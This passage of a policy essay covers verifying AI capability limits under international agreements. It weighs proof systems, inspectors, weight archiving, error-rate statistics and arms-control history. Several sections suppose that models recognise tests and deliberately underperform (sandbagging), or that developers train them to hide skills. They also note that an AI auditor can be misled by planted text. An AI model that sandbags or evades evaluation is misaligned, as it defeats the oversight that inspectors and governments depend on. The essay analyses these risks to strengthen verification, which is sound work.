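A slowdown of 50 or 90 times would be too expensive for serving every customer, but would add very little expense to a test of a few hundred short questions. The limits on what these systems can prove matter more. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and works only on models that use part of their network for each token. It also proves the output of a special version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and never picks words at random. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that of 192 replies produced in the ordinary way, none matched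 that version's preferred token at every position. Unless the company serves the whole-number version to its customers, the inspecting party would be testing a closely related model rather than the deployed one.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, compared a whole-number version of Qwen2.5 with the original. The two ranked different next tokens highest at 13.7 per cent of positions in a standard text, but the whole-number version scored only 1.4 percentage points lower on a broad knowledge exam. Sable can prove sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, far longer than FlashProve can. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits models that are already public.

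In Song's FlashProve-Next, the company runs its normal model instead of a whole-number version and later proves a random sample of the steps. At the default setting, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth raises the number of sampled steps from 315 to 2,073, and the work of proving them increases by a similar proportion.

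All these systems protect the weights but do not keep the test secret from the model's owner, and faster chips will not change that. The owner runs the model itself, so it has to see the questions, and the inspecting party has to see the answers to check the proof. The proofs are best suited to confirming which model is deployed, or to questions that the inspecting party is willing to use only once.

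Proof systems are also hard to adapt to new kinds of test. They can handle any question that fits the length limit, but a long agent task will not fit, and a different type of model can require changes to the proof system, as Solberg found when adapting Sable to newer models. Further training needs its own kind of proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, and at that size took about 131 seconds to prove the covered part of the work for a 512-token sample. Proving that a frontier model had been retrained on millions of tokens would take a very long time.

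### Inspectors in the room

If none of this equipment is ready, inspectors can do the testing in person. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit the developer and either observe the tests or run them alongside the company's own researchers. The model runs at full speed on its usual computers. Inspectors can bring any test the owner allows and follow up on surprising answers. They can also ask for further training of the model or a look at its internals, and the owner can approve these requests one at a time. This is by far the best option for open-ended probing by experts.

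The inspectors may learn how the company's software works, and the company's staff may see and remember the test questions. The computers belong to the company, so the inspectors also have to trust it about which weights are loaded, unless they can calculate the weights' fingerprint on their own equipment. Escorts help limit what the inspectors see, as they did in nuclear inspections, but they make it harder to keep the questions from the company.

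Moving the same inspectors to a jointly guarded site removes much of this difficulty. They would work on their own computers under the owner's supervision and could take home only the agreed result and whatever they remembered. Scher and Thiergart think this may work better than secure chips for retraining a model or working on its internals. They also suggest that two governments could jointly build an AI system to do the inspectors' work, so that neither would have to trust people employed by a foreign government.

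The working draft mentions an existing protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. An AI auditor also needs defences against text written to mislead it, which could appear in the files it reads or in the answers of the model it tests.

An agreement signed in the next year or two would probably have to start with supervised visits, and with secure chips for models small enough to run on them. If the parties expect the tests to keep changing, the jointly guarded site deserves most of the investment, because it is the only option that can keep both the model weights and the test questions secret while allowing almost any test method.

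### Keeping models for tests nobody has invented

Erasing everything after a test protects both sides, but it prevents anyone from applying a better test to the same model later. In the opening case, the seventh test appeared a year after ratification. By then the company might have replaced the model and deleted the old weights, leaving no way to find out what that model could do.

Olympic anti-doping authorities have dealt with the same problem by freezing athletes' urine and blood and testing it again when laboratories learn to detect more. The World Anti-Doping Code allows ten years from an alleged violation to open a case, up from eight before 2015. The International Testing Agency, which took over re-testing samples from the 2012 London Games, counted 73 violations and 31 withdrawn medals when the programme ended. Many of these violations were found with new methods that detect steroid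 traces that stay in the body longer than those the older tests looked for.

An agreement that requires developers to store their models could make it harder to hide what those models can do. A developer that trains its model to underperform has to fool today's tests, which it may be able to study. If it must keep the model, it also has to fool tests developed several years later. The working draft makes the same argument about records of a data centre's traffic, which inspectors could screen again with newer software.

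To rerun a model faithfully, the evaluator needs its weights and the software, settings and system prompt used at the time. The evaluator could learn much more from training records. Suppose a version saved in March solves most of a set of hacking tasks and the version released in May solves almost none. The data from the weeks between might show whether the developer removed the skill, as Moonshot did with its Kimi model and as an agreement should encourage, or taught the model to hide it. The weights of even the largest models fit on a few disks, but full training records could be enormous, so the parties would have to choose which versions and data to keep.

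In sport, drug-testing laboratories keep the athletes' samples. Few companies would accept a similar arrangement for their weights, and the working draft leaves the records with the owner and gives the inspecting party only the fingerprints. The fingerprints prevent forgery, and an owner that does not produce a record on demand fails the check. But a fingerprint cannot restore a model destroyed in a fire, accidental or not, so the inspecting party would want a second copy and the right to request random pieces of the archive from time to time.

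Archiving a second copy of a model's weights creates another target for theft. The owner could encrypt the copy and split the key with a neutral body, so that neither could open the archive alone. If the owner withheld its part of the key, its refusal would be obvious. Part of the risk also fades with time. If open-weight models stay only months behind the leading closed ones, three-year-old weights will offer a rival government little that it cannot already download. Training records may stay valuable for longer, because a company's methods can remain useful after a model is outdated, so there is a case for securing these records more tightly or deleting them sooner.

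The harder problem is what to do when an old model fails a new test. Anti-doping rules hold athletes responsible for a substance that was banned when they took it, even if no laboratory could have detected it then. This is reasonable for urine tests, since a better instrument finds only what was already in the sample. But a better harness can raise a model's score, and one written in 2029 might get more out of a 2026 model than anyone could have in 2026.

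Any limit on the effort that counts in a test must therefore be tied to a date. To judge whether a past deployment broke the rules, evaluators should limit themselves to the tools, prices and computing power that users had while the model was in service. They can drop that restriction to judge whether copies still in use are dangerous now. In either case, the developer should be blamed for a bad result only if other evidence shows that it knew, such as its own test results or training data that taught the model to fail. The parties also need a time limit, and ten years is probably too long for a technology that changes this fast. Without these protections, an honest developer would have every reason to keep as little as the agreement allowed.

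## What a result from a new method proves

Suppose the suspicious government in the opening case gets its way. The seventh test runs on the right model, nobody tampers with the machines, and the score is above the limit. The accused government replies that the test is wrong.

A party that uses a new test to accuse another of a violation has to know how often the test flags models that comply and how often it misses models that don't. The accused party should be able to rerun the test and get about the same score. Someone must also have shown that models with high scores tend to have the capability the agreement prohibits, because a test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing.

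### What one positive result is worth

Suppose developers declare 1,000 models and 5 per cent of them, or 50, breach the limit. A new test catches 80 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant models. It flags 40 of the 50 models in breach, along with about 48 of the 950 that comply. Of the roughly 88 flagged models, 40 are in breach, so a flagged model has about a 46 per cent chance of being over the limit. The chance is this low because compliant models are so much more common that even a 5 per cent false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct detections.

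In general, the chance that a flagged model is in breach is

P = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of models in breach, s the share of breaches the test catches, and f the share of compliant models it wrongly flags. If a second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag 32 of the 40 guilty models and only two or three of the 48 innocent ones. A model that both tests flag has about a 93 per cent chance of being in breach.

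The 5 per cent is the least certain number here, because nobody knows how many developers would cheat. Two governments could start from very different guesses.

| Chance of a breach before testing | After one positive | After two independent positives | After one negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 87% | 99% | 8% |

Suppose that before a test, an accuser sees a 30 per cent chance that its accusation is true, and an ally of the accused sees a 1 per cent chance. After one positive result, the accuser is nearly convinced, while the ally still thinks a false alarm is much more likely. Neither has made a mistake, because they started from different estimates. A second independent positive result brings their estimates much closer together.

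### Measuring the error rates

An evaluator can measure a test's error rates only on models whose true abilities are already known. A laboratory could make such models from copies of a published model by training one to be good at hacking, removing the skill from another, and training a third to have the skill but hide it. These constructed cases may be easier to classify than real ones, so the measured error rates would probably be somewhat too low.

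Sample size is also a problem. To be 95 per cent confident that a test wrongly flags fewer than 5 per cent of compliant models, evaluators must run it on 59 such models with no false alarms. For a rate below 1 per cent, they need 299. Few companies build frontier models, and models that share training data or a common ancestor tend to share quirks, so 59 models may amount to far fewer than 59 independent trials.

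Evaluators need separate evidence that a score reflects the capability. The dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests was about a similar link, between seismic signals and explosive yield. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007) recounts that European authorities, who knew their continent's geology, thought the signals that worried the Americans were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. After the 1988 joint experiment, analysts could use the yields measured on site to reinterpret the seismic data.

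The closest equivalent in AI to an on-site measurement is an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps human volunteers with a task. These trials are too slow for routine inspections, but evaluators could run them on a few models, find which scores on a quicker test correspond to real help for novices, and then rely on the quicker test until models have changed too much for the comparison to hold.

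### Why a second AI test may add little

On September 22, 1979, an American satellite recorded a flash over the ocean south of Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion. No seismic station or radiation detector recorded a matching signal, and despite long investigation there is still no agreed conclusion, according to GCSP. In August 1997, a small tremor under the Kara Sea, near Russia's northern test site, raised a similar suspicion. The United States and Russia consulted and obtained additional data, and the event turned out to be an earthquake.

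Agreement between a radiation detector and a satellite's optical sensor would have been strong evidence because the two instruments fail for different reasons. Two AI tests often fail for the same reason. Both may draw tasks from the same public material, which the model has memorized. They may also share a harness or grading program, and a mistake in either produces two false alarms.

If the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms and still catches 80 per cent of the breaches, about 24 compliant models and 32 in breach will fail both tests. A model that fails both then has a 57 per cent chance of being over the limit, instead of 93 per cent. A second test that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first adds no information. Evaluators should therefore choose a second method that works differently, such as open-ended probing by experts after an automated hacking test, even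 if it is less accurate on its own.

This problem affects negative results more. In the original example, a pass lowers the chance of a breach from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. But a model may recognize the test and deliberately underperform, or its developer may have trained it to do so. If this means the test catches only 20 per cent of models in breach, a pass lowers the chance only to 4.2 per cent. Ten more passes may not help, since a model that can underperform on one test undetected can probably do the same on similar tests.

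Sandbagging weakens positive results too, because fewer of the flagged models are then real breaches. In this case, only about 10 of the 58 flagged models would be real breaches, or 17 per cent. However, evaluators can examine a positive result more closely than a negative one, because a model that did nothing leaves much less to examine. They can read what the model did, check that its attack works, and test it on a fresh task to see whether it had memorized the answer. If these checks rule out nine out of ten false alarms, the share of flagged models that are real breaches rises to about 68 per cent.

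### Twenty years of practice with earthquakes

Seismologists learned their error rates by making mistakes. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) writes that the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismographs had detected the first fully contained underground test, in 1957, at distances of up to 400 kilometres. Knowledgeable scientists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a record from Alaska. But that record contained many other signals of about the same size within a day, so the new figure was little better founded than the old one.

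After a meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts and asked it to specify a monitoring system with seismic stations, communication links and data centres. The group did not have to settle whether anyone should stop testing nuclear weapons. It included scientists from both Cold War blocs and worked by consensus.

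The group ran three worldwide trials, mostly on natural earthquakes. In 1984 stations sent short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, largely over links built for weather reports. In 1991 they also sent full recordings. Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data. The last trial began in January 1995 with a single prototype centre in Arlington, and more than 50 countries took part. By the time it ended in February 2000, its analysts had reviewed 99,212 events.

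The last trial also exposed faults while there was time to fix them. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), written during the negotiations, the software sometimes overloaded. The network also located events less well in some regions, because stations were unevenly spread and the system still needed calibration. But the network could detect explosions down to at least one kiloton, so the diplomats who finished the test-ban treaty in 1996 had a working system to write into it. The system's software moved to the treaty organisation in Vienna, and many of the group's members went on to work there or represent their governments.

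Governments still find the format attractive. In 2024, Brazil and Norway were developing a proposal for a similar UN group on nuclear disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024).

### A faster group for AI

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) takes the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but thinks verification for AI cannot take two decades. Daley proposes short cycles of testing that the participants can revise, perhaps starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises. Participants would find out what a method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Daley writes mainly about monitoring computing power. The same arrangement could work for capability tests, but they would be harder to carry out.

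The seismologists learned mostly from earthquakes, which are plentiful and whose recordings give away few secrets. Published models could serve the same purpose for AI, since American and Chinese evaluators can already download the same file. Every few months, both teams could run the same new tests on the same models, including some that a third party had altered without telling them how. They would then publish both sets of scores and work out why the scores differed. This would use up some test questions, but the teams could withhold the most dangerous ones.

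Rock also stays the same, so what the group learned about a station in 1984 was still useful in 1995. Error rates measured on this year's AI models, however, may be wrong for next year's, especially if the new models are better at recognizing tests. Published models trail the best closed ones by some months, so the rates would always be slightly out of date for the models that matter most. A group of this kind could never hand over a finished system, so it would need permanent staff, steady funding and a way to withdraw a test's good rating quickly.

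It would also need to include China and the United States from the start. Error rates that one side measured alone will not persuade the other, as the American yield estimates showed.

### How sure is sure enough

Even when a method has good error rates, governments must still decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that no seismologist had produced either number. Both were political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

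In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) uses the history of the test-ban talks to argue that judging whether others are cooperating is a political problem in its own right, and that earlier theories wrongly treated its politics as a by-product of something else. In Gallagher's account, governments and factions use arguments about verification to get the security policy they already want. Those who dislike an agreement make the real difficulties worse, for instance by insisting on terms the other side cannot accept. The history ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified, a position that better seismographs could not have changed.

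Treaties offer some support for this view. AMC Insights (2026) scored how intensive their verification is, and gave START I 58.7 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. It found that politics at the time of negotiation explained the outliers, including the Biological Weapons Convention and Open Skies, better than the danger of the weapons did. The danger of a weapon may matter more in ordinary cases.

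Measurement still limits what a government can plausibly claim. In Daley's account of Gallagher's work, instruments have detection limits, cheating has costs and false alarms have measurable rates, so political considerations can sway the conclusion only within a range. In 1958 the Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on how many unclear events a proposed monitoring network would leave for inspectors each year. Console gives the Soviet estimate as 20 and the American one as 100. With so little data, each government could choose a figure that suited it, which is much harder to do after years of shared recordings.

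The same applies to the 46 per cent in the example. One government may want to act on it and another may want to wait for 93 per cent, and statistics cannot determine which is right. But if the accuser and the accused both accept the error rates, neither can claim that a single positive result is proof or that two independent ones are just noise.

The reply is weakest against deliberate evasion. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Daley describes it as real, but says its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and leaks. Opponents of a test ban assumed that everything would go right for the cheater, while supporters stressed how hard decoupling would be and what would happen if the cheater were caught. Sandbagging can lead to the same dispute, because someone who wants no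 AI agreement can always imagine a model that hides its abilities perfectly, and no experiment can rule that out.

It helps to specify which breaches matter. SIPRI concluded in the 1980s that the only workable standard was the old American one of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. A standard that treated every violation as equally important would not survive the political tension it created. For AI, that would mean asking whether a model could get past the tests and do serious damage before anyone noticed, and worrying less about a model that scored 52 against a limit of 50. Gallagher's remedy was for the parties to make more verification decisions jointly. Agreeing on a test's error rates before anyone is accused of a violation would be a modest start.

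### What to do when a result is disputed

The easiest response is to ask the accused for an explanation. Article IV of the test-ban treaty gives a state 48 hours to answer another party's request for clarification. In the AI case, that would be enough time to discover that the evaluators had loaded the wrong version of the model, or that the test answers were on a public website. Consultation achieves little if the accused refuses to let anyone inspect. After the Vietnam War, the United States alleged that Laotian and Vietnamese forces were using a Soviet-supplied toxin known as "yellow rain". Some scientists thought the substance was bee droppings. UN inspectors could not get into the area, and GCSP lists the controversy as unsolved.

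A neutral laboratory could repeat the test. Running the same questions in the same way would catch mistakes in the first run but not faults in the test itself, so the laboratory should also use new questions and its own software. With the error rates in the example, a negative result from an independent repeat would lower the chance of a breach from 46 per cent to 15 per cent. The negative result would be weaker evidence if the developer, warned by the first test, could have taught the model to underperform before the repeat. The laboratory should therefore test the weights that the developer committed to before the first run.

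The parties could also agree that a positive result from a new method may trigger an inspection but never support a finding of breach. A positive result that is right 46 per cent of the time is too unreliable to prove a breach, but it is a very good reason to look more closely. In the example, inspectors would examine 88 models instead of 1,000, and those 88 would include 40 of the 50 breaches. The 48 compliant developers flagged by mistake would have to accept longer testing and perhaps a search of their training records.

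Negotiators of the test-ban treaty argued about how automatic such inspections should be. Under a "red light" rule, an inspection would go ahead unless the Executive Council stopped it, while a "green light" rule required the Council to approve it first. The Acronym Institute records a French suggestion that a request relying on international data should go ahead automatically, while one relying only on a state's own intelligence should need approval. The final treaty requires approval in every case, and the Council has 96 hours to decide. The French idea would suit AI rather well. A positive result from a test with jointly measured error rates could start an inspection automatically, and one from a test that a single government developed in private would need a vote.

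A new method could have a trial period, during which evaluators record its results but nobody may cite them as proof. This gives everyone a chance to find the method's faults before a government's reputation depends on it. A long trial would be dangerous, because six months could cover most of a model's time in service and give developers time to study the test.

It would probably be best for a newly approved method to trigger consultation and inspection from the first day, but to count as evidence of a breach only after evaluators had measured its error rates on known models and the other side had reproduced the results. If the inspection cleared the model, the false alarm would still help improve the test, provided the parties agreed to record it as one. GCSP distinguishes actual breaches, which call for enforcement, from apparent ones, which call for repairs to the verification system.

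### Who gives the verdict

Arms-control treaties rarely let the people who collect the evidence decide when the doubts are small enough. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors report what they find, and the Board of Governors decides whether it amounts to non-compliance. If it does, the Board must refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Board referred Iran, which had kept nuclear work secret for 18 years, and the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. Both bodies consist of governments, and GCSP observes that considerations unrelated to the evidence often influence them.

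The test-ban treaty restricts its technical staff more tightly. Under Article IV, the secretariat processes, analyses and reports on data, but it may not recommend or state any conclusion about whether a party has complied with its basic obligations. Even on-site inspectors only gather facts from which each state can draw its own conclusion.

During the negotiations, the United States wanted the data centre to do little more than process data and pass it on. Many non-aligned countries objected that they could not analyse so many recordings themselves. According to the Acronym Institute, Germany took their side, arguing that sorting events by technical criteria was not a judgement on compliance and that it would be absurd for every country to build the same expertise.

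The German argument is stronger for AI, because very few governments can evaluate a frontier model. If an agency published only a score of 62 per cent, most governments would have to ask the United States, Britain or China what it meant. The agency's staff could also publish the test's measured error rates, the result of any repeat and the signs of sandbagging they had looked for, and leave a council of member states to decide whether anyone was guilty.

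The two governments in the opening case have no such council unless they create one. Each will judge the other, and the accused government is unlikely to rule against itself, whatever the error rates are. Those rates would matter more to others, such as allies deciding whether to support sanctions and legislators deciding whether to stay in the agreement.

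## Whether states would agree to such a clause

A government may refuse to let a rival run a new test, even one it accepts as accurate, because the rival might learn things unrelated to compliance. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to limiting weapons. They argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because it doesn't explain why states so rarely end that suspicion by letting inspectors look everywhere.

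### Enough access, but not too much

Their argument is that a state will agree to limits only if it expects to catch a cheating rival often enough to deter cheating. Satellites and spies are sometimes enough for this. When they aren't, the rival has to open its bases, factories or records to inspectors. But inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. If they learn enough, their government may gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this, so it refuses access. An agreement is then possible only if some level of access would reassure one side without leaving the other too vulnerable.

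Coe and Vaynman express the need for detection as an inequality. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal deters cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret work on a weapon succeeds in a given period, k is the cost of that work, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it. G is what the cheater gains from having the weapon, compared with what it would get after being caught. S is the most that the other side can offer the cheater for complying. The cheater loses S if the other side detects the attempt or if the weapon is finished, because the model assumes that everyone notices a finished weapon.

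Suppose S is 40, G is 100 and k is 2. If secret work has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, inspectors need a 31 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 40 per cent, they need a 92 per cent chance. Suppose also that any access giving more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would reveal too many military secrets. The two sides can then agree to limit a weapon that takes longer to develop, as in the first case, but not one that can be developed faster, as in the second. AI may be closer to the second case, because a developer can sometimes add a skill to an existing model with a short round of further training.

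In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing except compliance, however tempting it is to cheat. Coe and Vaynman therefore look for cases in which governments rejected inspections because inspections would have revealed more than compliance. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, since nobody could hide a battleship for the years it took to build. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how small its military stocks were, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

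In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors looking for medium-range missiles could go anywhere at any time. American officials later realized they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors could have visited plants working on radar and stealth technology. They proposed intrusive inspections at only one production plant, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' objections to inspections protected incompetence more than military strength. The two governments signed a treaty in 1987.

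The Soviet case could also support Gallagher's view that domestic politics matters most. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents of arms control succeed because the conflict between transparency and security is usually severe. But Soviet leaders changed their minds about how severe that conflict was largely because their opinion of their own generals had changed.

### Why AI is a hard case

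Some technologies make this conflict worse. Daley draws on research by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and are hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Inspectors who looked closely enough to learn what the fermenter is for would also see those secrets.

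American and Soviet negotiators had this problem in the late 1970s, when they discussed banning weapons that attack satellites. The Soviet side wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. Those talks failed, although the same governments agreed on limits for long-range missiles in 1979.

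AI models do badly on both counts. A model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team can find them for an attacker, and the weights are the same in both cases. The company that owns it may use the same computers to serve customers, develop its next model and work for the military. Daley places large computing clusters between silos and fermenters because they are easy to see but have many uses. Capabilities are harder to inspect than clusters because evaluating a model requires much closer access than counting chips does.

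### Agreeing to a method nobody has seen

A government that signs an open-method clause agrees to methods its experts cannot yet examine, whereas with a closed list they can assess what each method would reveal before it signs. Suppose each new method has an independent 3 per cent chance of exposing information the state must keep secret. The government might accept that risk for a single method, but if 20 are added over the life of the agreement, the chance that at least one exposes such information is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. A cautious government could refuse the clause for that reason alone, even if it fully intended to comply.

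A closed list has the opposite problem. If its tests catch 80 per cent of breaches in the first year and a third fewer each year after that, they catch only 24 per cent in the fourth. That is below the 31 per cent needed even for the slower weapon in the example. The agreement still protects the inspected state's secrets as well as it did at signing, but it no longer deters cheating.

A clause could limit new techniques to the access that inspectors already have, as the IAEA does. This would protect a state against new visits, but not against better analysis of what inspectors have already collected. Daley warns that the inspected party has to consider what a rival may learn from stored data with "tomorrow's systems". In Daley's examples, a long series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages might show how reliable a country's data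 centres are. A capability test could create the same risk. A rival might learn little from the transcripts today, but in 2030 a more capable AI might work out from them how the company trained its model.

Daley describes how an inspected state's fear of espionage can reinforce itself. The state restricts the data it provides, so its rival becomes less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use this uncertainty to demand more access, which confirms the inspected state's fear. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because it can extract more secrets from the same data as well as detect more cheating. A more capable inspectorate may therefore be harder to accept.

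Daley proposes a remedy called filterability. The parties would design each monitoring channel so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else, and so that the inspected party can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A technical body would state in advance what each method could reveal beyond compliance. It would also test how much leaks when inspectors repeat questions or combine the answers with other information, and limit how long they could keep the data.

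Under such a rule, the agency would have to show how much a new AI test could reveal, as well as whether it works, before the test could be approved. This is easiest to show when the model runs in a sealed facility that releases only agreed scores. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that the idea would work for large-scale AI computing against a hostile state. No such rule can control what an intelligence agency infers by combining the scores with its own sources. Filterability can still remove a good deal of avoidable exposure, and it gives an honest government something it can check, so it doesn't have to rely only on the inspectors' promises.

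The 2015 Iran deal gives some reason to think that states will accept open-ended inspection methods at sites where inspectors would see little beyond what they are there to verify. The deal paired its clause on "modern technologies" with close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants. Coe and Vaynman observe that it provided no such monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, and where inspectors might have gathered information useful for bombing Iran. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly limit what inspectors see by moving a model to a site that holds nothing else of value before testing it.

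### What happened in Iraq

Few inspectors have had as much freedom as those the UN Security Council sent to Iraq in 1991. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War, and the Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. The inspectors' special commission, UNSCOM, could choose its methods and demand access to any site, and Iraq could not veto a new instrument. Even so, this freedom was not enough to settle doubts about Iraq's weapons.

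Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law exposed it. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, but it kept obstructing inspectors in between. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that it did so to protect Saddam's life.

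Iraq's fear that inspections would endanger the regime was reasonable. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to search them, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had the job of hiding the weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam, so anyone who investigated it thoroughly would learn how to get past his guards. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites like these, and in captured recordings Iraqi officials discuss the danger to the regime.

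Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. By 2002, US intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of continuing programmes, but they knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them. A government that suspects sandbagging could reason about AI in the same way, treating a low score as almost no evidence of low capability and a refusal to run another test as an admission of guilt. It would be a mistake to write that inference into an agreement. A rule that keeps a model off the market until its owner accepts a test can pressure the owner without declaring it guilty.

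Coe and Vaynman conclude that if access had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to accept, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might have continued after a clean inspection. The case does show that a right to use any method is much less useful when the inspected state has good reason to think the inspectors are spies. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission that employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. An AI agency would need at least that much independence. It would also need the consent of the United States and China, since nobody could impose inspections on either.

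### Signing before everything is known

States do sign agreements whose effects they cannot predict. In a 2001 article, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos modelled flexible agreements, in which states that are unsure who will gain from a deal sign it for a limited time, learn how it works, and then renegotiate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, required its parties to meet 25 years after it came into force to decide how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

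This kind of flexibility reduces what a state risks by signing, so it could be combined with an open-method clause, which increases that risk. Suppose the open-method clause lapses every two years unless both governments renew it, and four new methods arrive in that time. The chance of at least one damaging exposure before a government can reconsider is then about 11 per cent, instead of 46. However, a government could let the clause lapse just before a new test would have revealed a violation. The agreement should therefore keep the methods already in use when the clause ends, so that a state can stop further additions without escaping the existing tests.

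Baker makes a different case for starting early, based on the history of nuclear inspections. Baker recommends an initial system that is openly incomplete but has flexible powers, so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. Inspections to stop the spread of nuclear weapons began with research reactors and grew to cover every nuclear facility in a country. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. In Baker's review, the strongest system of each kind had no known major failure, while some earlier ones missed serious violations.

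That record covers strong verification systems that began weak, so it doesn't show that most weak systems become strong. The Biological Weapons Convention was concluded in 1972 and still has no standing verification system. Negotiations to add one failed, partly because of concerns about commercial secrets. Governments can also act late. They greatly strengthened nuclear inspections only after discovering that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, and a comparable discovery in AI might come after a model had already done serious harm.

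Baker's proposal concerns checks on the chips that developers use for training. It is harder to apply to capability tests because the "flexible authorities" Baker recommends are what an inspected state has most reason to fear. One possible compromise follows the IAEA in separating new techniques from wider access. An AI agreement could begin by letting inspectors choose any test for published models, where a new test exposes very little, and leave access to secret models for a later agreement.

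### Two parties or many

The number of states that have to agree also matters. At the Alva Myrdal Centre's research sprint, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification systems of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100 in *Trust but Quantify*. They gave the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access, and somewhat less to whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover. They also counted the independence of inspectors and provisions on national technical means.

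| Agreement | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | The United States and the Soviet Union, later its successor states | 58.7 |
| New START | The United States and Russia | 56.8 |
| Treaty on medium-range missiles (INF) | The United States and the Soviet Union | 53.7 |
| Iran deal | Iran, six other states and the EU | 48.8 |
| Open Skies | 34 states | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states | 18.8 |
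| Antarctic Treaty | Many states | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | Many states | 13.8 |

On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher than those on low-risk ones. But Wan and colleagues find that multilateral agreements have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. They attribute the high American and Soviet scores to symmetry, since both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. This is encouraging for a treaty between the United States and China, at least if they see themselves as equals. However, the three highest scores all come from one pair of rivals, so they are weak evidence of what any other two states would accept.

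The scores also depend on the chosen weights, and none of the six variables measures whether inspectors can adopt new methods. START I ranks first even though its equipment lists were closed. Verification can be strict without allowing new methods, and the two superpowers insisted much more on strictness. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and agreed triggers for further checks more readily than deep access to models or training data.

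### Where governments stand

The United States and China have so far agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel, both from their September 2026 summit in Washington. Even these could expose sensitive information. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protect such information. They also have to decide which incidents to report, and Triolo thinks each government would first need a domestic system that requires its own companies to report them.

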